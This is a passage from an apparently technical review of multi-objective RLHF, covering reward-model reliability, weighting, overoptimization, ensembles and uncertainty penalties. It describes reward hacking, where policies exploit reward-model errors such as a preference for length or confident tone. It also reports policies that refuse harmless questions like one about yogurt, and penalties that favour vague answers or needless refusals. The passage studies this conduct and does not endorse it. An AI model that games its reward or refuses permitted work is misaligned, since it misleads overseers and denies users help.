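If a developer cares equally about both values, the statistically best weights also produce the least improvement in whichever value is harder to measure. The gains are proportional to ρ², so B improves only a quarter as much as A. If honesty is harder to judge than helpfulness, these weights yield an assistant that is much more helpful but only slightly more honest. A developer could reasonably raise the weight on honesty, but would then give up more helpfulness than they would with accurate scores.

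The same ellipse describes training with a KL penalty, if s is the square root of twice the KL divergence from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove an exact counterpart of the covariance formula given earlier for the first steps of training. It doesn't assume normal distributions. For the best policy at a given penalty τ,

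gain in true value = Cov( true value, exp(score/τ) / average of exp(score/τ) )

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. The score can be any weighted sum. If it is statistically independent of a value on those responses, training gains nothing on that value however weak the penalty. Since the formula needs only samples from the starting model, a developer could ask people to rate such a sample and estimate the true gain from each weighting before training. With a low τ the estimate would depend on a few high-scoring responses, so the sample would have to be large.

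Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared algorithms with the theoretical maximum reward for a given KL divergence on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n selection came close to this maximum, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. Better algorithms could therefore raise scores considerably, but the covariance determines how much of the increase is real.

### Where real reward models are worse, or better

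In practice, a reward model's errors are rarely independent of the other values. Suppose A is helpfulness, B is harmlessness, and the harmlessness model overrates vague answers, so its errors have a correlation of −0.5 with A. With equal raw weights, the gain in A then drops from 0.79 to 0.13. A developer who knows about this pattern can subtract the predictable part of the error, much as ArmoRM does for length, which would raise B's reliability from 0.50 to 0.55.

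The normal distribution also overstates the benefit of strong selection. In the illustration, the developer could recover 1.25 on both values just by drawing about 230 responses instead of 16, but this is the least trustworthy of its predictions. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the highest scores mostly belong to responses with large errors, and further selection can gain little or nothing. The illustration also keeps reliability fixed, but in practice a reward model often becomes less reliable as training changes the policy.

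### Can errors cancel out?

How much adding several scores reduces the effect of their errors depends on how the values are related. If four independent values each have a score with a reliability of 0.5, the sum also has a reliability of 0.5, because differences in the true values average out as fast as the errors do. If each pair of values has a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the sum rises to about 0.71, but this doesn't guarantee an improvement in each value.

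Averaging several reward models for the same value is more promising. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the reward of a policy trained on the average of n models approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. In the illustration, averaging four models of B with independent errors would give a reliability of 0.76. But if half of the error variance is common to all four, the reliability is only 0.59, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.63. Some shared error is likely, because reward models trained on the same comparisons reproduce the same annotators' mistakes. Averaging helps by producing a better score for the value, so its benefits are not evidence that better weighting can make up for poor reward models.

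A group of reward models can also indicate which scores to distrust. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules for discounting uncertain scores are cases of one formula:

effective score = −β × log( average of exp(−r/β) )

Here r stands for the different models' scores for one response, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight models give a response 1 and two give it 0. For very large β, the effective score approaches the plain mean of 0.8. It is 0.59 at β = 0.5 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, and it approaches the lowest score, 0, as β approaches zero. For normally distributed scores, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a related discount within GRPO by shrinking the advantage of any response whose score has a wide prediction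 interval.

This is the best counterexample to the third premise, because a discount for each response can carry new information. Suppose B's score is exact for half of the responses and has a noise variance of 6 for the other half. A developer who knows which half is which can raise B's effective reliability from 0.5 to 0.76, but this is hard to know. As Hahami and colleagues point out, the discount is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate, and a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of 71%. If all the models make the same mistake, they will agree on the wrong score and there will be no discount. Statistical theory doesn't determine the direction of the adjustment either, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper raises uncertain scores instead of lowering them.

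### Does human tuning add information?

Developers choose weights by training a few versions, reading the outputs and adjusting, which brings in human judgment that the reward models lack. So the third premise is too strong as a description of what laboratories do.

But a handful of weights can capture very little of what testers notice. If they find that the assistant has become less honest, the developer can raise the weight on honesty, which moves the policy along the ellipse without specifying which claims were false. In the illustration, standardized scores give a sum of 1.87, and perfect tuning raises it to 1.97. Raising B's reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 (pairwise accuracy from 67% to 70%) gives 2.00 with standardization alone. If testers' judgments can improve the reward model even that much, they are more useful for that than for tuning the weights.

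Human adjustment does not always help either. Gans cites a 2023 study of radiologists who knew that an AI system's probability estimates were well calibrated. Many still overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

Weights that vary by prompt could make up for more of the reward models' flaws, provided they draw on information other than the reward scores. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, trained a small network to choose weights for each prompt, guided partly by the reward models and partly by how easily the policy could reproduce high-scoring responses under those weights. When they replaced the network's weights with ones computed directly from the reward scores, the results were worse than with random weights. This isn't very surprising, because the formula favors whichever objective a response already scores highest on, but it does show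 that processing the same scores again need not produce useful weights.

### Are many attributes harder to game than one?

Nineteen attribute scores would be harder to fool than one overall score if their errors were independent, because a trick that raised one score would leave the others alone. But ArmoRM's attributes share a backbone and mostly tracked verbosity before correction, so writing more would have raised many scores at once.

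One large enough error in an attribute score can give a response an undeservedly high weighted sum, even if its other scores are accurate. Using only the lowest attribute score would reduce this risk, but a single mistaken low score could then give an excellent response a low overall score. Using many attributes is sensible if their errors differ, which a developer can test by checking how often the attribute scores have the same errors on human-labeled responses.

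### How each family of methods inherits the errors

Weighted-sum training passes reward model errors directly to the policy. Gans writes a faulty score as α × true quality + (1 − α) × a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as the KL penalty's weight, τ, falls. Suppose α is 0.7. A plain answer with a quality of 0.9 and none of the feature scores 0.63, while a confident answer with a quality of 0.6 and the full feature scores 0.72. If both start out equally likely, training with τ = 0.1 gives the worse answer 71% of their combined probability, and τ = 0.01 gives it almost all. Another objective can offset the error only if its score happens to penalize the same feature.

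Weighted-sum training also has a drawback unrelated to reward model errors. Gans proves that when the KL penalty is weak enough, a policy trained on one set of weights concentrates on the best response for those weights and serves users with other priorities worse than a system that picks a response after learning their priorities. Methods that postpone the choice of weights can avoid this loss, which is a good reason to use them, but they still depend on the reward models' scores.

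In constrained training, error in a reward model changes how much true improvement a limit on its score requires. If a developer in the illustration requires B's average raw score to rise by 0.7, true B rises by only 0.175. To get a true rise of 0.7, the developer would have to require a rise of 2.8 in the score, and the best possible gain in A would be 1.08, compared with 1.62 if B's score were exact. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced the MOPO method, which enforces lower bounds directly on pairwise preferences without scoring individual responses, so it is exposed to errors in the preference labels instead of errors in the scores.

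Methods that combine specialists inherit whatever each specialist has learned. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe their technique as free from reward models. That is true of the mixing step, but in two of their main experiments they had trained the specialists with PPO against off-the-shelf reward models. The mathematics shows why this matters. An ideally trained specialist has multiplied each response's starting probability by exp(rᵢ/τ). Mixing raises each specialist's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies them, which gives each response a probability proportional to

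starting probability × exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/τ )

This is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum, which still contains every scoring error. Choosing one token at a time only approximates this policy. Parameter averaging, as in Rewarded Soups, doesn't follow this formula, but if a model trained for harmlessness has learned to refuse harmless questions, the merged model will still have some of that tendency.

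A policy that takes weights in its prompt learns what they mean from the reward models' scores. Lee and colleagues add an adversary that shifts training toward the weightings the policy serves worst. The adversary finds those weightings using the same reward models, so extra training goes wherever scores are low, whether the responses are bad or the reward model is mistaken. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an older method, depends on the scores even more directly because it writes target scores into the prompt and trains the policy to imitate responses that received them.

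Methods that guide a fixed model during generation also depend on reward models, but indirectly. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) trains a guide that adjusts the probability of each next token, using response pairs labeled by open reward models. If a reward model labels the wrong response as better, the guide learns to steer toward it. Xie and colleagues also used a guide with 7 billion parameters to steer a model with 65 billion, so a small reward model's mistakes can spread to a far more capable model.

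Xu and colleagues use reward scores both to guide the weights and to select the best-scoring 70% of responses for training. In the similarly named but unrelated *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a separate model rewrites a finished response to improve it on objectives described in words. The rewriting model doesn't handle numbers, but it was trained on pairs of responses in which one had been judged better. For the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, those judgments came from open reward models.

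### Fronts drawn with the training scores

Researchers usually compare these methods by plotting each policy's average scores at different weightings. They often summarize the resulting front by its hypervolume, the area or volume of score combinations that it matches or beats. The plot is only as reliable as the reward models that supply the scores, which are often the same models used in training.

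| Work | Source of the training signal | What scores the main results | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Open reward models | The same reward models | Reward models not used in training |
| Shi and colleagues | Off-the-shelf reward models, in two experiments | Off-the-shelf reward models for the same qualities | Standard benchmarks, in another experiment |
| Xie and colleagues | Open reward models that label pairs | The same reward models | Sample responses |
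| Xu and colleagues | Reward models that guide weights and select responses | Apparently the same reward models | Sample responses |
| Yang and colleagues | Reward models, GPT-4 or human experts, depending on the dataset | GPT-4 | Tests on objectives absent from training |

A front drawn this way can show that a policy responds to changes in the weights, and that one method raises the given scores more than another or does so more efficiently. But it contains no information about reliability. In the illustration, the front of standardized training scores is a circle with a radius of 1.77 whether B's reliability is 0.9, 0.5 or zero. With the weights that maximize the expected sum, the average raw scores for A and B are both 1.58, so the policy looks perfectly balanced, but the true values are 1.58 for A and 0.39 for B. A second scorer whose errors were independent of the first's would reveal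 the gap.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that higher rewards alone don't make a complete case for a method. Xie and colleagues report an 18.5% gain in hypervolume over the previous best method on a safety task. That gain is therefore good evidence of better optimization, but weaker evidence that the answers are safer.

In the most useful check, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's existing responses with reward models that had played no part in training. Their method still had the best front, which suggests that its advantage didn't come only from fitting the original scorers better. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. The new scorers also make errors, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

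The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model, which was built on GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. With a high weight on harmlessness, policies refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. The problem affected every method on HH-RLHF but not on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is appropriate. Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues took their HH-RLHF setups from the earlier work that supplied the original model, so the fault may have affected their results too.

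Faults like this can make objectives appear to conflict when they don't. When Lee and colleagues compared the helpfulness and harmlessness models on HH-RLHF responses, the two ranked only 26% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that conflict is real, since agreement was equally low on BeaverTails. But an answer about yogurt can be both entirely helpful and harmless, so any conflict the front shows there comes from the reward model's mistake. No choice of weights would correct that mistake, but a better harmlessness model would remove the conflict.

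Evaluations that don't use the training scorers are more convincing. Shi and colleagues combined three existing models and tested the result on standard benchmarks. The best combination reduced toxic output to nearly zero on one benchmark and improved results in coding, math and general reasoning by 8% to 33%. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses with reference answers. On HH-RLHF, where reward models had supplied the training labels, their 7-billion-parameter rewriter won 81% of comparisons on average, against 64% for weighted-sum training. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had also supplied the labels, the figures were 50% and 31%. The rewriter's lead was about as large when GPT-4 had not supplied the labels, so it probably didn't just learn the quirks of one scorer.

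## Too much optimization against several reward models

The trade-off calculations in the previous section left out overoptimization, the stage of training when higher reward scores no longer mean better responses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Using several reward models adds a further difficulty because some fail sooner than others.

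### How true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of overoptimization. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. During optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

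They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization reduces the improvement. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β but almost the same α, so training could go further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

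Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer with plentiful data on helpfulness but only a few hundred judgments about honesty might therefore have one usable reward model and one nearly useless one. Policy size had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model.

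The KL penalty helped no more than early stopping would have. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, but it did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their gold model may also share mistakes with the smaller models, and the experiment leaves out any gap between annotators' choices and what people really want. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern without a gold model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

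### Rare, very large errors

Random noise in the scores doesn't necessarily make true quality decline. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the average true value still rises with the score, as the earlier formula for reliability implies. Gao and colleagues show that this also holds approximately if the noise always stays within narrow limits. Quality did fall in their experiments, so something else must have contributed, and they mainly attribute the fall to responses that were unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already far too long.

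Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the starting model writes a response from one badly overrated group one time in a million. A new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change.

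How much the policy's average score rises depends on the size of the largest errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the most overrated one-in-a-million responses have errors of about 5 points, and the average score rises by 0.05. If an error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x above 1), the standard deviation is similar, at 0.87, but the most overrated one-in-a-million responses have errors averaging 150 points, and the average score rises by 1.5. In both cases, the responses are no better if the errors are unrelated to the true value.

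Even rarer responses can raise the score more at an even smaller KL divergence. So with errors like these, no KL penalty is strong enough to guarantee that a higher score brings a real improvement. The average of exp(score/τ) in the formula for the best policy becomes infinite, so no best policy exists.

This is a limiting case. A real policy chooses among a finite number of responses, so its scores have a maximum, and training can only reinforce overrated responses that the policy writes. We can't tell from the decline that Gao and colleagues observed whether their reward models had heavy-tailed errors. But a single score with such errors is enough to spoil a weighted sum, because a 150-point mistake outweighs any ordinary difference in the other scores. A developer can limit the damage by capping each score before adding it, although training then doesn't reward improvement beyond the cap.

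### Why one stopping time does not suit every objective

If each reward model starts to fail at a different distance, no single stopping point is best for every objective. Suppose the true gains on objectives A and B both follow the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, but β is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, as if B had the smaller reward model. For simplicity, let each gain depend only on the policy's total distance from the starting model.

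| Where training stops | Distance d | True gain in A | True gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At B's peak | 1.95 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| At the peak of the sum | 2.72 | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| At A's peak | 4.48 | 1.79 | 0.45 |

Training until the gain in A peaks destroys more than half of the gain in B, while stopping when B peaks gives up a fifth of the possible gain in A. Lowering B's weight can delay the decline in B, but a fixed weight that works well for a short run may be wrong for a long one.

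Retraining the reward models is another option. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k equal stages, with a freshly trained reward model for each stage, adds βd log k to the final true value. The benefit is greatest for the reward model with the largest β, so a developer with a limited labeling budget should retrain that one first. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which they did not test. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

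### Stopping each objective at its own point

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop each reward model's score at the right level within a single training run. To their knowledge, this was the first study of overoptimization against a combination of rewards. They trained GPT-2 to read part of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and write the next line.

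Two scores compared this line with the one in the original conversation. METEOR, an automatic measure developed for machine translation, rewards matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score comes from a classifier that sorts lines into types, such as questions and statements of information. The score is 1 if both lines are the same type and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other automatic measures as a substitute for human judgment. Three measured similarity to the original line, and three measured variety and length. The researchers chose them so that pushing either training score too far would eventually lower the average, not to model human preferences. The study therefore tests a remedy in a setting designed to produce the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is.

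They first trained policies on each of the two scores separately, without a KL penalty. Both times, the evaluation rose and then fell, and they define the proxy point as the score at which it peaked. They then plotted the evaluation against both scores, fitted a smooth surface and took its highest point as the joint proxy point. Its values differed from the proxy points found in the separate runs.

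Correlation between the scores can explain why. Let x and y be two scores measured from their starting levels, and suppose that

true quality = 1 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

Quality is then highest when both scores equal 1. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 1.2, because the improvement in y makes up for pushing x slightly too far. Likewise, if training on y alone raises x by half as much, quality peaks at y = 1.2. A developer who combines these results and aims for 1.2 on both scores will overshoot both. If training on either score instead lowers the other by half as much, quality peaks at 0.4 in each case, and a developer who aims for 0.4 on both will stop much too soon.

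Once they had the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues turned the usual objective around. Ordinary RLHF maximizes reward and uses a KL penalty to hold the policy back. Their most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to reach its proxy point, θᵢ. Training maximizes

−KL(policy, starting model) + Σ μᵢ × (average score i − θᵢ)

The multipliers μᵢ are weights that change during training. When a score is below its threshold, its multiplier rises and training pushes the score up harder. When the score is above the threshold, the multiplier falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. In practice, each multiplier was kept between −1 and 1, and the KL term, which keeps the model close to the starting model, had a weight of 2 minus the sum of the multipliers. For example, if METEOR's multiplier is 0.8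 and intent's is −0.3, an update rewards METEOR, penalizes intent and gives the KL term a weight of 1.5.

This version finished with the best evaluation score. Ordinary PPO with fixed weights did worse, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had used ten preliminary runs to choose its weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. A version that only required the scores to reach their thresholds did almost as well as the best one. It overshot the intent threshold, which may explain the small difference. Another version maximized the rewards but set the proxy points as upper limits. It did worse than the other two versions, probably because its multipliers and scores swung up and down during training.

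The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. The main experiments used 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. When the researchers lowered both by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, training pushed the scores beyond their useful range and the policy ended up worse. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones, as the example above suggests.

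They had tuned PPO and the constrained method for runs of 128,000 steps, and then ran both for three times as long. The constrained method was more stable. This makes sense because it stops rewarding the policy for raising the two scores once both have reached their thresholds, while fixed weights keep rewarding increases in both.

Finding the thresholds takes several training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for them during a single run twice the normal length. The search evaluated the policy at different pairs of thresholds and moved toward better ones. It produced good policies with much less total computation, but the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good pair. Searching over five or ten objectives would be much harder.

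This evidence is encouraging but limited. The policy was small and already old in 2023, there were only two scores, and neither was a reward model trained on human preferences. An automatic average replaced human judgment. A later constrained method failed in tests with two rewards, so the approach doesn't work everywhere.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs some access to the true measure, because a developer can't tell from the reward scores alone where they stop being useful. The developer can pause training occasionally and ask people to judge a sample of responses. This requires far fewer human judgments than scoring every response, but it still adds new information about the objective. The constrained method therefore improves on fixed weights partly because it uses better measurements, not only because it combines the scores better.

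### Discounting doubtful scores

Another approach, which the previous section introduced, is to give less credit to doubtful scores. The simplest version trains several reward models for the same objective, called an ensemble, and uses

cautious score = r − c × u

where r is the average of their scores, u is the standard deviation of their scores and c sets the degree of caution. This is called a lower confidence bound. Suppose one response has an average score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while another has 0.7 and 0.1. With c = 1 their cautious scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second response now ranks higher. If every response had the same uncertainty, the subtraction would lower all the scores equally and training would not change.

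Separately trained reward models have no common zero, so two that agree on every comparison can still give scores ten points apart. This gap would look like great uncertainty. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps each ensemble member's scores centered near zero.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models in a version of Gao's experiment. They compared three rules for combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they also ran the experiment with a quarter of the training labels flipped.

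With best-of-n selection, the lowest-score and variance rules prevented any decline in quality up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The plain average did not when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the same two rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

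More recent methods make other parts of training more conservative. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty by the variance of the scores, which penalizes the policy more for moving toward a response whose score is uncertain. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, both using the average score of ten reward models. When scored by a larger reward model, 29% of the ordinary PPO policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the new method. The average reward was not significantly different (0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the new method).

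The method therefore made bad outcomes less likely without making the typical outcome better. In six further tests with larger policies, the risk of ending up worse than the starting model also fell, but sometimes only slightly, for example from 48% to 41%. Those tests are less informative because the language models that supplied the uncertain training scores also defined the true scores.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their method, PET, repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of several responses and trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to an ordinary response's, while still predicting the human choices in its training data. This lowers high scores that the data do not support. They tested PET on summarizing online posts, using a policy and reward model with 1 billion parameters each.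 The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 25.6%, so training against the ordinary reward model without a penalty made the summaries much worse. Errors that are independent of quality, even heavy-tailed ones, can keep the average response from improving when training favors higher scores, but they alone don't tend to make it worse. The ordinary reward model must therefore have overrated some kinds of bad summary in particular.

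The pessimistic model prevented this collapse, even though the policy moved very far from the reference policy. Such distance is therefore a warning sign but not harmful in itself. On summarization, however, the best result with PET was only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. PET was clearly better on a second task, writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3 against 91.8.

A related method measures distance from the starting model by the reward model's internal features instead of by response probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features differ from those of the starting model's responses. The penalty is greater in directions where those responses vary little, since the reward model has seen few examples there. The paper shows mathematically that this amounts to giving less weight to rewards in uncertain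 directions.

The newest work concentrates on better estimates of uncertainty. In UARM, the GRPO method from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a single reward model predicts a range for each score. The researchers adjust the width of these ranges on separate data so that they contain the true rating about 90% of the time. GRPO then multiplies each response's advantage by a reliability weight:

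weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the range for that response. The signal variance is the variation within the group that noise does not explain. Suppose a user asks for a brief tip. In a group of answers that averages 9, a long, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good brief one scores 8. Ordinary GRPO would strongly reinforce the long answer and slightly discourage the good one. If the long answer's score has a very wide range, its weight will be close to zero, so it will have little influence.

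Scores with narrower ranges were more reliable. For the half of responses with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings, compared with 36% for a random half. For the severity of harm, on a different dataset, the figures were 98.5% and 85%. But the paper's reported experiments cover only the accuracy of reward predictions, although its abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking. It leaves tests of policies trained with UARM to future work. The ranges may also be too narrow for the unfamiliar responses that appear during training, because they were adjusted using familiar ones.

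*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty across several datasets and model sizes. None was consistently best. Whether the reward model started from a language model already trained in reward modeling mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, so uncertainty estimates may not improve with scale alone. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method best prevents overoptimization.

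### Mistakes that all the reward models share

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 20% of bad responses. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate only about 3 in 10,000 bad responses. But if a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers, makes all of them overrate the same 10% of bad responses, taking the lowest score does not protect against those errors. Training also makes the policy more likely to produce these responses, because it favors whatever scores highest after the discount.

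Coste's ensemble members probably shared many errors, since they were trained on the same data from the same starting model and differed only in their random seeds. The ensembles still worked well, but the test was probably easier than real training, because flipping labels at random creates noise, whereas real annotators often make the same mistakes, such as preferring longer answers. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensemble members shared failures, and in which using the lowest score sometimes worked worse than using the average because the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. Training the members from different base models and on different annotators' judgments would make shared errors less likely, but would cost more.

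The variance rule can also discount a response too heavily, making it more pessimistic than taking the lowest score. In the earlier example, where eight reward models give a response 1 and two give it 0, the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 0.72, but subtracting ten times the variance gives −0.8, which is below the lowest score of 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution of scores within the ensemble could justify such a low value.

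### Uncertainty penalties with several objectives

When some objectives are harder to measure than others, a penalty on uncertainty can also teach the policy to avoid claims that are difficult to check, even when they are probably true. Suppose a user asks whether a dietary supplement works. A vague answer and a specific, well-supported answer both score 0.5 for helpfulness, with no uncertainty. The honesty model gives the vague answer 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the specific answer 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4, because it can't easily judge the claims. The specific answer is ahead by 0.3 before the penalty, but if the penalty coefficient c is above 1, the vague answer gets the higher total and training favors it.

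The same penalty would encourage unnecessary refusals if applied to harmlessness. If the reward model's safety score is uncertain for a chemistry answer but reliably high for a refusal, the penalty favors the refusal. This may be the right choice for questions about explosives, but it would make the assistant much less useful to a student asking about acids.

Shrinking scores according to their reliability also disadvantages the objective that is harder to measure. In the earlier best-of-16 illustration, applying UARM's weight to each objective separately would produce the weights that maximize the expected sum. Those weights improved B only a quarter as much as A.

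The units of the scores can make this worse. If one reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely as another's for the same real differences, its variance will be 100 times as large. Subtracting the same multiple of each variance would then penalize the first objective much more heavily for no good reason. A developer should at least put the scores on a common scale before discounting them. The standard deviation is safer here because it grows in proportion to the scores.

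The available experiments don't show how serious these problems are in practice. Coste's, Banerjee's and Xu's groups trained policies on a single objective, while *RewardUQ* and UARM reported no policy training. Moskovitz and colleagues used two scores but didn't estimate the uncertainty of either. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that earlier work had not examined how reward models with several outputs relate to reward hacking. A useful experiment would give one objective far fewer labels than another, train policies with and without an uncertainty penalty, and report the true value of each objective separately, because a better average could hide a loss on the objective with fewer labels.

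Until such results exist, a developer could use the cautious score as a minimum requirement for each objective instead of subtracting uncertainty from the total. For example, training could require the lower confidence bound on honesty to reach a certain level and then maximize helpfulness. The policy could not make up for doubtful honesty by being more helpful, although it might still meet the requirement with vague answers. Uncertainty estimates can also show where to collect more human judgments, as *RewardUQ* discusses. If the honesty model's scores for medical claims are uncertain, asking experts to judge more of these claims makes the scores more reliable, while a larger penalty only makes the policy avoid the subject.

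## How combining rewards favors some objectives over others

Suppose a developer gives honesty a written weight of 0.8 and helpfulness a written weight of 0.2. If honesty scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1, helpfulness will still influence training more. An objective's effective weight, or its influence on the policy's updates, depends on its written weight, how much its scores vary, how they relate to the other scores, and how easily the policy can earn them. An objective can therefore have less influence than the developer intended even when every score is exact.

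### Scores that vary more have more influence

With several rewards, developers who use GRPO usually add them up for each response and then compare the totals within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence this gives each reward. For large groups, they prove that

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Cᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Cᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is simply σᵢ/σ. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. In the example above, multiplying by the written weights leaves standard deviations of 0.08 for honesty and 0.2 for helpfulness, so the correlations are 0.37 and 0.93.

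MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

advantage = sum over all rewards of (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / σᵢ

If each reward is standardized before the rewards are added, K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Shifting or rescaling a reward then doesn't change the advantage, which is convenient when the reward models come from different developers.

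Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several options, here 50, called arms. Each arm had a fixed true value, and each of three rewards was this value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. To make the problem harder, the researchers subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. GRPO raised the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO raised all three.

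On average, the three rewards in this test all favor the same arms, so they don't really compete. GRPO did poorly because noise in the first reward dominated the total. For a policy that picks arms at random, the plain total correlates at only 0.30 with an arm's true value, compared with 0.91 for the normalized total. But the third reward alone correlates at 0.995, so adding the other two makes the signal worse even after normalization.

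Normalization gives a noisy score as much influence as an exact one. In the earlier best-of-16 illustration, the expected sum was highest when the standardized noisy score had half the weight of the exact one. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability, and they leave finding better weights to future work. Estimating reliability requires outside evidence about true values, whereas standard deviations can be computed from the scores alone.

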